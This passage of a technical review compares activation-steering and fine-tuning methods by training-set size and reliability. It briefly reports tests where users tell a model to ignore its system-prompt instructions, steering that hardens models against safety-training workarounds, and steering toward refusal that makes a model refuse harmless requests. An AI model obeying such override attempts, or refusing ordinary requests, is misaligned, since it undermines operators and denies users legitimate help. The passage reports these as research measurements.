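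On SIQA, JoLA's accuracy rose from 42.8% without training to 66.2% with 200 examples. Increasing the data a hundredfold, from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, added less. Over that range, the plotted scores for both JoLA and LoRA stay roughly between 70% and 78% on SIQA and between 72% and 78% on WinoGrande, so LoRA's advantage at 100,000 examples is at most a few points.

These curves provide little evidence about low-rank edits such as LoReFT, because JoLA's edit has a different form and the slides include no curve for ReFT. ReFT's curve could cross LoRA's at a different point or not at all.

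### How well the crossover size is known

The results at the largest training sizes are less certain than they look, because those sizes exceed the known sizes of the datasets. Hu and colleagues, who compiled Commonsense170K, list 33,400 training questions for SIQA and 63,200 for WinoGrande. Lai and colleagues plot results at 50,000, 80,000 and 100,000 examples for both datasets but don't explain where the additional questions came from.

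The larger training sets may contain repeated questions, in which case the last points measure the effect of longer training, not more data. Drawing 100,000 questions at random from 33,400, with repeats allowed, would give only about 31,700 different ones. The sets may also include questions from other datasets. Either way, only five of the ten points from 20,000 upward fit within the published dataset sizes: 20,000 and 30,000 for SIQA, and 20,000, 30,000 and 50,000 for WinoGrande.

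LoRA also seems to have learned less from the large training sets than it could have. Its WinoGrande scores in these curves never exceed about 78%. *ReFT* cites 84.3% for LoRA with the closely related Llama-3 8B and reports 87.4% for LoReFT, both trained on all of Commonsense170K. Adila and colleagues reached 86.4% with full fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B on only 9,250 WinoGrande questions. Better-tuned LoRA would probably have overtaken JoLA with fewer examples, unless tuning would have helped JoLA as much.

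The learning rate is one possible cause. The JoLA paper's schedule divides it by about ten at each unit of training time. If that unit is one pass through the data, the third pass changes the parameters very little.

Small errors in accuracy can shift the estimated crossover considerably, because the two curves approach each other slowly. JoLA led LoRA by 2.8 points on SIQA with 200 examples. If this lead shrank by the same amount with every doubling of the training set and reached zero six doublings later, at 12,800 examples, it would fall by about half a point per doubling. An error of one point in either method's accuracy would then shift the crossover by about two doublings, to roughly 3,000 or 50,000 examples. The standard error from SIQA's 1,954 test questions alone is about one point.

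No one appears to have repeated JoLA's measurements of accuracy across training-set sizes, but other experiments include comparable points, and their results differ from JoLA's. When Adila and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 9,250 WinoGrande questions, JoLA did no better than guessing, while in the slides it scores at least about 72% at that size. With tuned learning rates, LoRA's average score across their six tasks was 3.8 to 8.8 points higher than JoLA's, depending on the model. Four of those tasks had fewer than 10,000 training examples.

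The two studies use different prompts and training procedures, so neither refutes the other. But the crossover between JoLA and LoRA moved from above 10,000 examples to perhaps below 9,000 when a different group trained the models, so it depends on how well each method is tuned as well as on the methods themselves.

### LoReFT with 1,000 examples

The closest thing to an experiment on training set size for LoReFT is the UltraFeedback comparison, which covers only two sizes. LoReFT's win rate was 81.9% with 1,000 examples and 85.6% with about 64,000. With 1,000 examples, it still matched LoRA, RED and full fine-tuning trained on the full set. The 3.7-point gap is about twice the standard error of the difference between two such scores, so the additional data probably helped, by around 0.6 points per doubling.

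The comparison lacks a run of LoRA on the same 1,000 examples. If LoRA had also lost only a few points, the result would show that this task needs little data, whatever the method. This is quite plausible because a pretrained model mainly has to learn the style of a helpful reply, and 1,000 full written answers provide far more training signal than 1,000 multiple-choice questions.

### Two ratings of data efficiency

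Published summaries differ on whether ReFT learns well from few examples. In a table in the JoLA paper, Lai and colleagues mark ReFT, RED, LoFiT and JoLA as data-efficient, but not LoRA, BitFit or full fine-tuning. They say activation editing is often effective with as few as 100 examples. Ostermann and colleagues found no such advantage for ReFT in their 2026 review and gave it the same neutral rating as LoRA.

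The neutral rating fits the evidence better, including the JoLA paper's own results. With 200 examples, ReFT usually did slightly worse than LoRA, and RED did worse than LoRA in all six columns. These results contradict the accompanying table, where ReFT and RED are listed as data-efficient and LoRA is not. Averaging over settings may have lowered ReFT's scores, but it affected LoRA too.

Ostermann and colleagues use the neutral rating for mixed evidence and for questions that researchers have barely studied, so it doesn't mean that the methods have been shown to be equal. They describe their ratings as indicative. For ReFT they cite only the 2024 paper, whose one small-data result on this scale is the run with 1,000 instructions. They also note that training fewer parameters with LoRA does not automatically mean needing less data, and this applies equally to activation edits.

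### Constant vectors that match LoRA

The most extensive recent comparison finds almost no difference between a very small edit and LoRA. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, trained one constant vector per layer and added it at every token. They tested it on 17 reasoning and knowledge tasks with 18 models, usually with three random seeds. Average accuracy was:

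| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 62.0% |
| Constant vectors | 74.6% |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 74.5% |
| Full fine-tuning | 71.8% |

On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the vectors have about 40,000 trainable parameters and the LoRA update has 9.2 million. Averaged over models, however, the two methods' accuracies differed by at most 1.2 points on any task. LoRA's accuracy also changed by only 0.3 points between rank 1 and rank 64. These results suggest that the number of trainable parameters does not determine how well a method learns.

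This comparison doesn't vary the training set size, so it can't confirm or rule out a crossover, but it makes a large gap at either end of the size range less likely for tasks of this kind. Full fine-tuning's low score may reflect its settings, since it can in principle learn anything the other two methods can.

To find out why such a small edit is enough, Gröger and colleagues took trained LoRA updates and replaced what each one adds with its average over many inputs. The model then received the same shift for every input, and it kept 85% of LoRA's gain on the 17 tasks. Most of LoRA's gain therefore came from a constant shift, which a much smaller edit can also provide.

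The share was lowest, at 74%, on two tasks that the model could not have known beforehand, a letter cipher and an arbitrary lookup table. But when Gröger and colleagues trained constant vectors directly on these tasks, the vectors did as well as LoRA. A small edit should run out of capacity first on tasks like these, so the tables were evidently small enough for the vectors to store.

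## Changing a behaviour with ten to two thousand examples

People often use activation edits to change how a model writes rather than its accuracy. They may want it to mention a topic, use rarer words or reply in another language. Most of these behaviours need no new knowledge, so a small edit could be enough. There are rarely more than a few hundred examples to learn from. Scoring these behaviours is harder than scoring a multiple-choice test, because a program can check only some of them by exact match and most need a second language model as a judge.

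### AxBench and rank-1 ReFT

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) set up a test of this kind that later work has adopted. It covers 500 concepts, such as references to the Golden Gate Bridge, for each of two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 answers that mention it, for less than half a cent in total, and the unedited model wrote 72 ordinary answers.

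A judge scores concept, instruction-following and fluency from 0 to 2. Bao and colleagues later used the same scale to compare token positions. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which a single low score reduces more than it would an ordinary average. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and any 0 gives 0. For steering vectors, Wu and colleagues try 14 strengths on five instructions, then score the best strength on five others.

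They also designed ReFT-r1, a rank-1 edit that uses one vector w of length 1 both to detect a concept and to steer toward it. The detection score of token i is

aᵢ = max(0, hᵢ · w)

and during training the edit is

new hᵢ = hᵢ + āw

where ā is the average of the k highest detection scores in the text. If four tokens score 0, 3, 1 and 0.5 and k is 2, then ā is 2 and every token receives 2w. The loss is the usual next-token loss plus a penalty on the remaining detection scores, which pushes the detector to respond to only a few tokens. At run time a fixed strength from the search replaces ā, so ReFT-r1 ends up as an ordinary steering vector.

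The overall scores were:

| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| LoRA | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Mean-difference vector | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| Vector trained at strength 1 | 0.072 | 0.001 | 0.024 | 0.008 |

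LoReFT beat LoRA in all four settings and matched prompting on the smaller model. On the larger model, prompting did much better than every other method. The comparison slightly favours the steering vectors, because LoReFT and LoRA were trained on the 72 answers that mention the concept, without a search over strengths.

Methods that detect a concept about equally well can differ widely in how well they steer a model toward it. Wu and colleagues measured detection by the probability that a text with the concept scores higher than one without it. Mean-difference vectors averaged 0.942, linear probes 0.940 and ReFT-r1 0.938. When used for steering, they scored 0.239, 0.098 and 0.543, respectively.

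### Training at many strengths

Gradient descent can train a good steering vector, despite the low score in the last row of the table. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) showed that the score was low because of how the vector was trained. They drew the steering strength at random at each training step instead of keeping it at 1, and they searched more widely for good hyperparameters. These changes raised the average score over the four settings from 0.03 to 0.65, with the same form of edit and the same next-token loss.

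They then replaced the loss. Their method, RePS, needs two answers to each of 72 instructions, y_c with the concept and y without it. With the edit switched on, it compares how probable the model finds them:

Δ = β log p(y_c)/|y_c| − log p(y)/|y|
loss = −log sigmoid(Δ)

Dividing by the lengths |y_c| and |y| keeps long answers from dominating. The weight β measures how much more probable the unedited model finds the ordinary answer, with a minimum of 1, so the loss puts more weight on y_c when the unedited model would hardly ever write it. A second term covers the opposite case. It removes the positive part of the activation along w,

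new h = h − max(0, h · w) w/|w|²

and then rewards the model for preferring the ordinary answer. One vector thus learns both to add the concept and to take it away.

The next table averages over the two layers of each Gemma 2 model. The results for the two larger Gemma 3 models cover 100 concepts at one layer.

| Method | Loss | 2B | 9B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | – | 0.71 | 1.07 | 1.49 | 1.55 |
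| Steering vector | next-token | 0.62 | 0.68 | 1.22 | 1.23 |
| Steering vector | RePS | 0.68 | 0.76 | 1.23 | 1.27 |
| LoRA, rank 4 | next-token | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| LoRA, rank 4 | RePS | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| LoReFT, rank 4 | next-token | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.13 |
| LoReFT, rank 4 | RePS | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.44 |

RePS helped steering vectors and LoRA on every model, but much less on the larger ones. The rank-4 edits were ahead on the 2B model, but the single vector was far ahead on the 27B model. LoReFT may have fallen behind because it edits only the prompt here, while the larger models' answers could be 768 tokens long. Too little capacity can't explain it, because LoReFT can reproduce a fixed vector at any token it edits. Wu, Yu and colleagues also say that a more thorough search over settings might have raised LoRA's and LoReFT's scores.

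A user can try to argue a model out of following its prompt, a weakness of prompting that these scores don't measure. The researchers used 20 rules of the kind an operator puts in a system prompt to test whether each method could suppress the behaviour when the user told the model to ignore its instructions. On the 12B model, the better of two prompting defences scored 0.43 and the RePS vector scored 0.87.

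### Learning the strength along with the direction

Searching for a strength takes hundreds of sampled answers for every new vector. Bao and colleagues avoid the search by writing the edit as αv and training the strength α together with the direction v. A training step then changes the edit by

(Δα)v + α(Δv) + (Δα)(Δv)

Adam, the usual optimiser, moves each parameter by roughly its learning rate, regardless of the gradient's size. Bao and colleagues show that in very wide models all three terms stay moderate in size only if the two learning rates are inversely proportional. They also start α in proportion to √d and the entries of v in proportion to 1/√d. In a model of width 4,096, these factors are 64 and 1/64. The constants still need tuning, but only once for each layer and model.

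They combined this with edits to only four prompt tokens, two at each end, and trained on 72 examples per concept. The AxBench scores cover 500 concepts for each Gemma model and 100 for Qwen:

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 1.075 | 1.060 |
| Every token, searched strength | 0.663 | 0.788 | 0.798 |
| Every token, learned strength | 0.736 | 0.821 | 0.919 |
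| Four prompt tokens, learned strength | 0.758 | 0.859 | 1.049 |
| Four prompt tokens, learned strength, preference loss | 0.803 | 0.905 | 1.102 |

The learned strength beat the searched one on all three models with the next-token loss, and on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen with the preference loss. On Gemma-2-9B with that loss, the RePS vector with a searched strength was marginally better (0.892 against 0.886). The best prompt-only vector beat prompting on the smallest and the largest model.

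Steering did a lot of damage to other abilities, and the amount depended mostly on which tokens it was applied to. Bao and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-32B toward 50 concepts while it solved problems from a short version of GSM8K. Its accuracy was 97% without steering and 93% with a prompt asking for the concept. It fell to 78% when the vectors were applied only to the prompt tokens and to 7% when they were applied to every token. Training on this data rewards mentioning the concept but does little to penalise bad arithmetic.

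### A strength that depends on the activation

A single strength, searched or learned, treats every token alike. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (CLAS) keeps one fixed direction in each layer but computes the strength afresh for each token:

new h = h + (c · [h, 1])d

The notation [h, 1] means the activation h with a 1 appended, so c has one more number than h, and its last number is a constant added to the strength. For example, if c = (0.5, −1, 0.2), the strength is 1 − 1 + 0.2 = 0.2 for h = (2, 1) and 2.2 for h = (2, −1). If every number in c except the constant is zero, CLAS reduces to a fixed steering vector.

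CLAS has the form of a rank-1 DiReFT edit with its output direction frozen. On Llama-3.1-8B, it trains 32 × 4,097 = 131,104 numbers, while rank-1 DiReFT trains 262,176. The frozen direction comes from a probe trained on the last-token activations of about 200 prompts, each labelled yes or no for whether it contains the concept. The preferred probe, the Recursive Feature Machine, repeatedly fits a predictor, finds the directions in which its output changes fastest, and gives them more weight in the next fit. The leading direction becomes the steering vector. The vector c starts at zero and is trained with next-token loss on ten prompts with full completions. Ten more completions are used to decide when to stop.

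The prompts leave out the wanted behaviour or ask for the opposite. One task is to write C++ when the prompt names no programming language, and another is to reason step by step when the prompt asks for the answer alone. Each task has 50 test prompts. ReFT (in its DiReFT form) and LoRA have rank 1 and learn from the same ten completions without the labels. The fixed-strength method uses the same direction as CLAS and the best of 20 strengths. Average accuracy over ten tasks was:

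| Model | Fixed strength | ReFT | LoRA | CLAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 52.5% | 65.1% | 62.4% | 58.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.0% | 76.8% | 78.8% | 86.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.6% | 73.7% | 82.9% | 83.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75.1% | 84.9% | 77.9% | 88.4% |

CLAS was ahead on the three larger models, though on Llama-3.1-8B its lead over LoRA was smaller than the sampling error. Tuning CLAS on that model took about three minutes per task, compared with 65 minutes for the search over fixed strengths. However, stating the task in the prompt did about as well as CLAS. Averaging the per-task scores for prompting gives 86.8% on Qwen and 55.9% on the smallest Llama.

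A few tasks account for much of the difference between these averages. On Qwen, CLAS scored 89% at answering in needlessly complex vocabulary, while LoRA and ReFT scored 32% and 31%. Without that task, CLAS's average lead over LoRA shrinks from 7.5 points to 2, and its lead over ReFT from 9.5 to about 4. CLAS did worse at translation into Chinese and French, scoring 77% while LoRA and ReFT both scored 98%. On the smallest Llama, CLAS scored 8% on translation and ReFT 66%, which accounts for most of ReFT's overall lead there.

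CLAS improved most over fixed-strength steering on tasks that require more than a change of tone. Averaged over the four models, it was 34 points better on step-by-step arithmetic and 22 points better on translation. It was only 1.5 points better at turning negative film reviews positive and 5 points worse on complex vocabulary, where steering every token the same way already works.

In another test, the model had to return a structured record with a negative rewrite of a text in one field, a positive rewrite in the next, and an exact copy in the third. A fixed steering strength can't do this because it makes the whole output either more positive or more negative. After training on ten examples, CLAS reversed the steering direction between the two rewrites and left the copy almost perfect.

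ReFT and LoRA did not perform consistently better at ranks 4 and 8, but the researchers also cut the learning rate to a third at those ranks, so these results are weak evidence about the effect of rank itself.

### Knowing when not to steer

A strength that varies with the activation could in principle fall to zero on unrelated prompts. To see whether it does, the researchers steered each model toward one task and tested it on all of them, this time with prompts that stated each task. The table gives the average change in accuracy over the four models, in percentage points:

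| Steered toward | CLAS | LoRA | ReFT | Fixed strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step arithmetic | −3.1 | −3.0 | −6.9 | −8.0 |
| Refusing toxic prompts | −13.4 | −19.6 | −27.3 | −5.4 |

CLAS did less damage than ReFT in both cases, but it did not reliably switch off on prompts it should have left alone. When steered toward refusal, the largest model lost 88 points on general-knowledge questions and 85 on translation, probably because it had begun to refuse harmless requests. Ten completions provide little evidence for learning which prompts c should leave unchanged.

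A separate gate can supply that evidence. AlphaSteer, an existing method, learns from about 12,000 general prompts when to leave the activation unchanged. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FineSteer*, argue that ordinary prompts are too varied to model from a small sample, so they model the prompts that do need steering. They find the main directions in which those prompts' activations vary, collect them in a matrix V, and compute for a new prompt

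s = |Vᵀ(h − μ)|² / |h − μ|²

where μ is the average activation of the prompts that need steering. The score s is the share of the prompt's squared distance from μ that lies within those directions. If that squared distance is 100 and 80 of it lies along them, s is 0.8. The gate then applies a sigmoid to ws + b, so only two numbers, w and b, remain to be learned from general prompts.

Weng and colleagues compared the two methods with 2,000 general prompts each, on models steered to refuse attempts to get around their safety training. The first figure in each pair is the rate of compliance with harmless prompts from XSTest, a test of needless refusals, and the second is accuracy on GSM8K:

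| Method | General prompts | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | 92.8 / 87 | 96.4 / 97 |
| AlphaSteer | 12,000 | 88.0 / 91 | 95.7 / 95 |
| AlphaSteer | 2,000 | 60.0 / 87 | 70.4 / 55 |
| FineSteer | 2,000 | 89.9 / 92 | 95.5 / 94 |

With AlphaSteer trained on a sixth of the data, models refused many harmless requests, and Qwen scored 40 points lower on arithmetic than with the full training set. FineSteer performed almost as well with the smaller set. Weng and colleagues ran both methods, and more tuning might have helped AlphaSteer, but FineSteer's result makes sense because its gate has so few parameters to learn.

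FineSteer combines a gate with a steering vector computed for each prompt, and an ablation on Qwen tested the two parts separately. Removing the gate cut GSM8K accuracy from 95% to 34% but left truthfulness on TruthfulQA about the same. Replacing the prompt-specific vectors with one fixed vector barely affected GSM8K accuracy but lowered truthfulness from 54.3% to 50.9%, which erased more than half of the gain over the unedited model's 48.4%.

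### Correcting a fixed vector

Another way to combine a fixed direction with learning is to keep the steering vector and train a small correction on top of it. Sterz, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *ReCoVeR the Target Language*, do this for models that reply in the wrong language. From translations of the same sentences, they compute each language's average activation and subtract the average over all languages. The fixed edit adds the difference between the target and source vectors, scaled to a set length. The trained version adds a low-rank term that depends on the activation and on both language vectors:

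new h = h + fixed edit + AB[h; r_target; r_source]

They trained A and B on 4,400 examples in 18 languages. In one test, the models had to answer questions in a language other than that of the prompt. The table gives the share of lines in the right language, followed by the share of correct answers:

| Model | Unedited | Fixed vector | With correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.1 / 16.6 | 93.7 / 25.4 | 91.4 / 40.6 |
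| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.0 / 27.8 | 88.1 / 32.1 | 90.9 / 32.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 35.7 / 17.9 | 76.1 / 27.4 | 83.0 / 29.4 |

The fixed vector, which needs no example answers, produced most of the change in language. The correction's main benefit was the 15-point rise in Llama's correct answers, and some of that may come from training on good answers in general. The correction also transferred less well to Turkish, a language missing from the training set. When Gemma had to answer in Turkish, it got 35.6% right with the fixed vector and 24.5% with the correction.

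Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, go to the other extreme and train nothing. They convert a mean-difference vector v into a rank-1 update for each attention head and MLP neuron:

ΔW = λukᵀ

The output direction u is v scaled to length 1, so the update can move the output only along v. The input direction k is proportional to Wᵀv, so the change is largest on inputs where the component already writes strongly along v. As in CLAS, the direction is fixed and the strength varies with the input, but here the strength comes from a formula rather than from c.

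λ depends on g, the cosine between v and the component's average output. Components with |g| below a threshold get no update, and the others get one proportional to the amount by which |g| exceeds the threshold. With a threshold of 0.1 and a divisor of 0.4, a component with g = 0.3 gets λ = 0.5, one with g = −0.5 gets λ = −1, and one with g = 0.05 is unchanged. The updates merge into the weights, so the edited model runs at its original speed. At equal performance on other tasks, Sun and colleagues report average gains over the best steering baseline of 17.2% in safety and 9.8% in truthfulness.

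### What the fixed direction contributes

CLAS differs from ReFT in two ways that its main results don't separate. It trains half as many numbers, and it has 200 labels that ReFT never sees, plus 100 more for choosing the probe's settings. The researchers also ran CLAS with random directions, which use no labels, and this serves as a control. Averaged over the same ten tasks and four models, accuracy was:

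| Direction | Strength | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (unedited model) | – | 24.9% |
| Random | Fixed | 29.7% |
| From labels | Fixed | 66.6% |
| Random | Learned (CLAS) | 64.5% |
| From labels | Learned (CLAS) | 79.1% |
| Learned (rank-1 ReFT) | Learned | 75.1% |

With a random direction, CLAS scored about 11 points below ReFT. Training fewer parameters therefore did not help by itself, and the advantage of CLAS over ReFT must come from the labels or from differences in training.

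It is still surprising that a random direction works at all. Even steering a single dimension in each layer reached 62.5%. A random direction may work because it overlaps slightly with every useful one, and training can choose the sign and size of the push separately for each token in each layer. The labelled direction mattered most for style, where it raised the score for complex vocabulary by 70 points, compared with 7 for a random direction. Both directions gained 62 points on C++, and the random direction did better on translation, gaining 56 points to the labelled direction's 47. A direction derived from labels can evidently separate two kinds of prompt well but work poorly for steering.

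The detection tests support this distinction. Averaged over layers and models, the labelled directions distinguished prompts with the concept from prompts without it 95% of the time, compared with 70% for the directions ReFT had learned, 72% for LoRA's and 67% for random ones. This makes the labelled directions more useful for monitoring a model with the same vector that steers it. But the researchers had fitted the labelled directions to exactly this kind of prompt, and they tested only the output directions of ReFT and LoRA, not the vectors with which those methods read the activation. The labelled and ReFT directions both steered well on most tasks, even though they were almost perpendicular, with average cosines of 0.01 to 0.03, close to what chance gives at these widths.

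More completions removed most of the advantage. The next table averages over the four models:

| Completions | CLAS | LoRA | ReFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 79.3% | 68.8% | 68.3% |
| 100 | 82.7% | 85.0% | 82.3% |
| 450 | 83.9% | 81.2% | 82.4% |

These figures include an eleventh task on which LoRA and ReFT failed almost completely with ten completions. Excluding that task reduces CLAS's lead with ten completions from more than ten points to about four. LoRA was ahead on average with 100 completions, and CLAS was ahead again with 450, by less than three points. LoRA's accuracy fell on all four models between 100 and 450 completions, so CLAS's lead at 450 may reflect LoRA's settings more than its capacity.

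The number of training steps also grew with the data. Each update used ten examples and training lasted at most eight passes, so there were at most eight updates with ten completions and 80 with 100. At the learning rate for ReFT and LoRA, eight Adam updates can change each parameter by about 0.024. The constant in c had a much higher learning rate, so it could change by about 0.8 on Llama and 4 on Qwen, close to the largest strengths in the fixed-strength search. ReFT and LoRA might have done better on the same ten completions with more passes or a higher learning rate.

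The labels take little work to produce. For most tasks, the researchers made them by putting the same prompts into two templates, one that states the task and one that doesn't. But anyone who can write that instruction can also put it in the prompt, or use it to have another model write more completions. LoRA with 100 completions and no labels outperformed CLAS with ten completions and 200 labels. The experiments never varied the number of labels, so it is unknown whether 20 would be enough. AUSteer's selection of dimensions kept improving up to a few hundred contrast pairs.

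Fixing the direction therefore helps mainly when completions are very scarce, labels are easy to make and the behaviour is a matter of style. Learning the strength helps more broadly, and raised accuracy by about 13 points with labelled directions and 35 with random ones. Once about 100 completions are available, learning the direction as well lowers accuracy little or not at all, and the remaining reason to fix it is that the same vector can also serve as a detector.

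## How consistent the results are across tasks, seeds and settings

An average over many tasks can hide cases where a method does nothing or makes results worse. Researchers first raised this concern about mean-difference steering vectors. According to *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025), Tan and colleagues found in 2024 that many behaviours did not respond to these vectors at any layer or strength. Some were "anti-steerable", meaning adding the vector made the wanted behaviour less likely.

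A steering vector can also work on average but shift the model's preference the wrong way on some prompts. If it raises the preference for the wanted answer by 1 on 70 prompts and lowers it by 1 on another 30, the average gain is still 0.4. Tan and colleagues traced part of the effect on individual prompts to accidental biases in the data.

Experiments can differ in their task, sample of training examples, random seed and settings. The seed determines an edit's starting values and the order of the examples, and the settings include the layer, strength and learning rate. If two studies differ in several of these ways and their results disagree, we can't tell from the results alone which differences caused the disagreement.

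### Which behaviours respond to steering

Bas and Novak made mean-difference vectors for 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. For each behaviour they combined ten prompts, five asking for it and five asking for the opposite or something neutral, with 20 questions, which gave 200 examples. GPT-4.1 then scored how strongly the steered answers showed the behaviour, from 0 to 100:

| Type of behaviour | Steering | Prompting the same model |
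|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Undesirable behaviours, such as flattery and deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak conclude that steering can amplify tendencies the model already has but can't supply knowledge about a person or role. This is plausible for public figures. The rest of the ranking is less secure, because stock characters and style cues reached higher peaks than personality traits in their search over steering strengths. The steered answers also averaged only 44 for relevance, compared with about 80 for prompting, so many of them showed the behaviour without answering the question.

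The distance between the two average activations did not predict which behaviours steering would work on, and its correlation with the behaviour score was −0.05. This is consistent with the success of Bhattarai and Alhanai's signal-to-noise ratio, since a large distance means little if the activations within each set are widely spread.

Bas and Novak also varied the number of examples. With few examples, the behaviour score peaked at a low steering strength, while with more examples it kept rising at higher strengths. They take this as a sign that more data gives a more stable vector, but they plot the result for only one behaviour, a vegan persona.

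Part of the pattern may come from the vector's length. Noise in an average makes the estimated vector longer, and more examples reduce the noise. If the true vector's squared length is 0.05 times the variance within the sets, a vector estimated from five examples per side has an expected squared length of 0.05 + 0.2 = 0.25 on that scale. With 100 examples per side, it is 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.06. The five-example vector is about twice as long, so unless the researchers rescaled the vectors, using it at strength 2 moves the activation about as far as using the 100-example vector at strength 4.

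### Bad directions and bad searches

Researchers who steer every behaviour at the same layer and strength may miss the combination that would have worked. In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026), Robertson, Zhu and colleagues argue that a useful single direction often exists but can take a lot of searching to find. They tested 20 concepts, such as apathy and a habit of describing everything in terms of cooking, on three models with 2 to 70 billion parameters. They tried up to 50 combinations of layer and strength for each concept. Steering worked over a wide range of combinations for some concepts and only a narrow range for others.

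Steering tended to work well at layers where the difference vectors pointed in similar directions. This alignment can be measured before any steering, by computing 500 difference vectors at each layer, from five pairs of prompts and 100 questions, and averaging the cosine between every two of them (1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular). Searching only the 15 best-aligned layers reduced the trials needed to reach 95% of the best score from 13.7 to 8.2 on average, with almost no change in the best score. Restricting the search this way did noticeable harm in 8 of the 60 combinations of concept and model.

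The same vectors help to predict which concepts will be difficult. Robertson and colleagues define a concept's granularity as

granularity = average cosine within a question / average cosine over all pairs

Suppose the difference vectors for any one question have an average cosine of 0.6. If the average over all pairs is 0.5, the granularity is 1.2, and the direction hardly changes between questions. If the average over all pairs is 0.2, the granularity is 3. Different prompts then give similar directions for the same question, but the direction changes from one question to the next.

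A single vector is a poor compromise in the second case. When many unit vectors have an average pairwise cosine of c, their mean has an average cosine of about √c with them, which is 0.71 for c = 0.5 but only 0.45 for c = 0.2.

Concepts with higher granularity tended to reach lower best scores (a correlation of −0.46) and need more trials (a correlation of about 0.4), but granularity leaves most of the difference between concepts unexplained. The published significance levels are consistent with a calculation over all 60 combinations of concept and model. Because the same 20 concepts recur in each model, this is weaker evidence than 60 independent cases.

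The correlation with the best score also shows that a better search for layers and strengths would not make every behaviour steerable. Tan and colleagues had already tried all of them and still found behaviours that did not respond. A low-rank edit with several directions could in principle follow a direction that changes from question to question, but Robertson and colleagues tested only fixed vectors.

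### The share of the gain that remains with fewer examples

Yang and colleagues built SteerScope, the broadest of these reliability tests, which has 15 measures. For each of 500 concepts, a language model wrote 144 examples in 72 pairs, each with one answer that contains the concept and one that doesn't. A method's gain is its overall AxBench score minus the unedited model's.

With n training examples, a method's sample efficiency is

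efficiency(n) = 100% × gain(n) / gain(144)

A method that gains 0.6 with 36 examples and 0.8 with all 144 has an efficiency of 75% at 36. Yang and colleagues measured efficiency at 6, 12, 36 and 72 examples, on 50 concepts with ten prompts each.

The share can exceed 100% for two reasons. The researchers chose each method's strength using all the data and kept it for the smaller training sets, so an edit trained on fewer examples may happen to suit that strength better. The models also sampled their answers at random, so even an identical edit would score slightly differently on a second run.

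The share of the gain that a method keeps is meaningless for weak methods, because it is calculated by dividing by a number close to zero. If the full gain is 0.02 and chance can move the smaller gain by 0.02 either way, a method that really keeps all of its gain could appear to keep anywhere from 0% to 200%. Yang and colleagues therefore leave out methods whose full gain is below 0.1. In a related test with the same cut-off, 10 of 23 methods fell below it on the 2-billion-parameter model. One was AUSteer, which had raised question-answering accuracy in Feng and colleagues' experiments but had no measurable effect on concepts in this test.

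The differences between methods were largest with the fewest examples. Like the mean-difference vector, HyperSteer kept a relatively large share of its gain on the 9-billion-parameter model. HyperSteer is a network that generates steering vectors from written descriptions, and it has already trained on many concepts, so it doesn't learn each new one from scratch.

Gains at two training sizes can be compared only roughly, because the figures for 24 examples come from a separate test with different prompts and partly different concepts. Prompting needs no training examples, and its scores in the two tests differ by at most 7%, so larger differences probably reflect the training data.

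| Method | 2B: 144 examples | 2B: 24 examples | 9B: 144 examples | 9B: 24 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.84 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 1.06 |
| Rank-1 edits trained to copy a prompt, all layers | 0.95 | 0.63 | 1.18 | 0.91 |
| LoReFT, rank 4 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.92 | 0.59 |
| LoRA, rank 4 | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| Steering vector trained with RePS | 0.63 | 0.20 | 0.88 | 0.58 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.58 | 0.23 |
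| Mean-difference vector | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.35 | 0.21 |

LoReFT kept just over 60% of its gain on both models. The mean-difference vector kept about 60% of its gain on the larger model but 12% on the smaller one, so even a method that needs no training can need a fair amount of data. With 24 examples, LoReFT did much better than both LoRA and the mean-difference vector on both models.

LoRA's collapse on the larger model may come from its settings. Its learning rate there was 0.005, more than five times its rate on the smaller model and over 12 times LoReFT's. The number of training steps could matter too. If the runs on less data made as many passes through it as the full runs did, ReFT-r1 dropped from 72 steps to 12, while LoReFT dropped only from 48 to 24.

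### Variation between training samples

To measure sample sensitivity, Yang and colleagues trained each method on five different samples of 24 examples per concept. They kept the training seed fixed and removed the randomness from the answers, then computed the standard deviation of the gain for each concept and averaged it over concepts. On the smaller model, the results were:

| Method | Average gain | Standard deviation between samples | Deviation as a share of the gain |
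|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-1 edits trained to copy a prompt | 0.63 | 0.12 | 19% |
| LoReFT | 0.53 | 0.12 | 23% |
| LoRA | 0.39 | 0.10 | 25% |
| RePS vector | 0.20 | 0.08 | 40% |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 61% |
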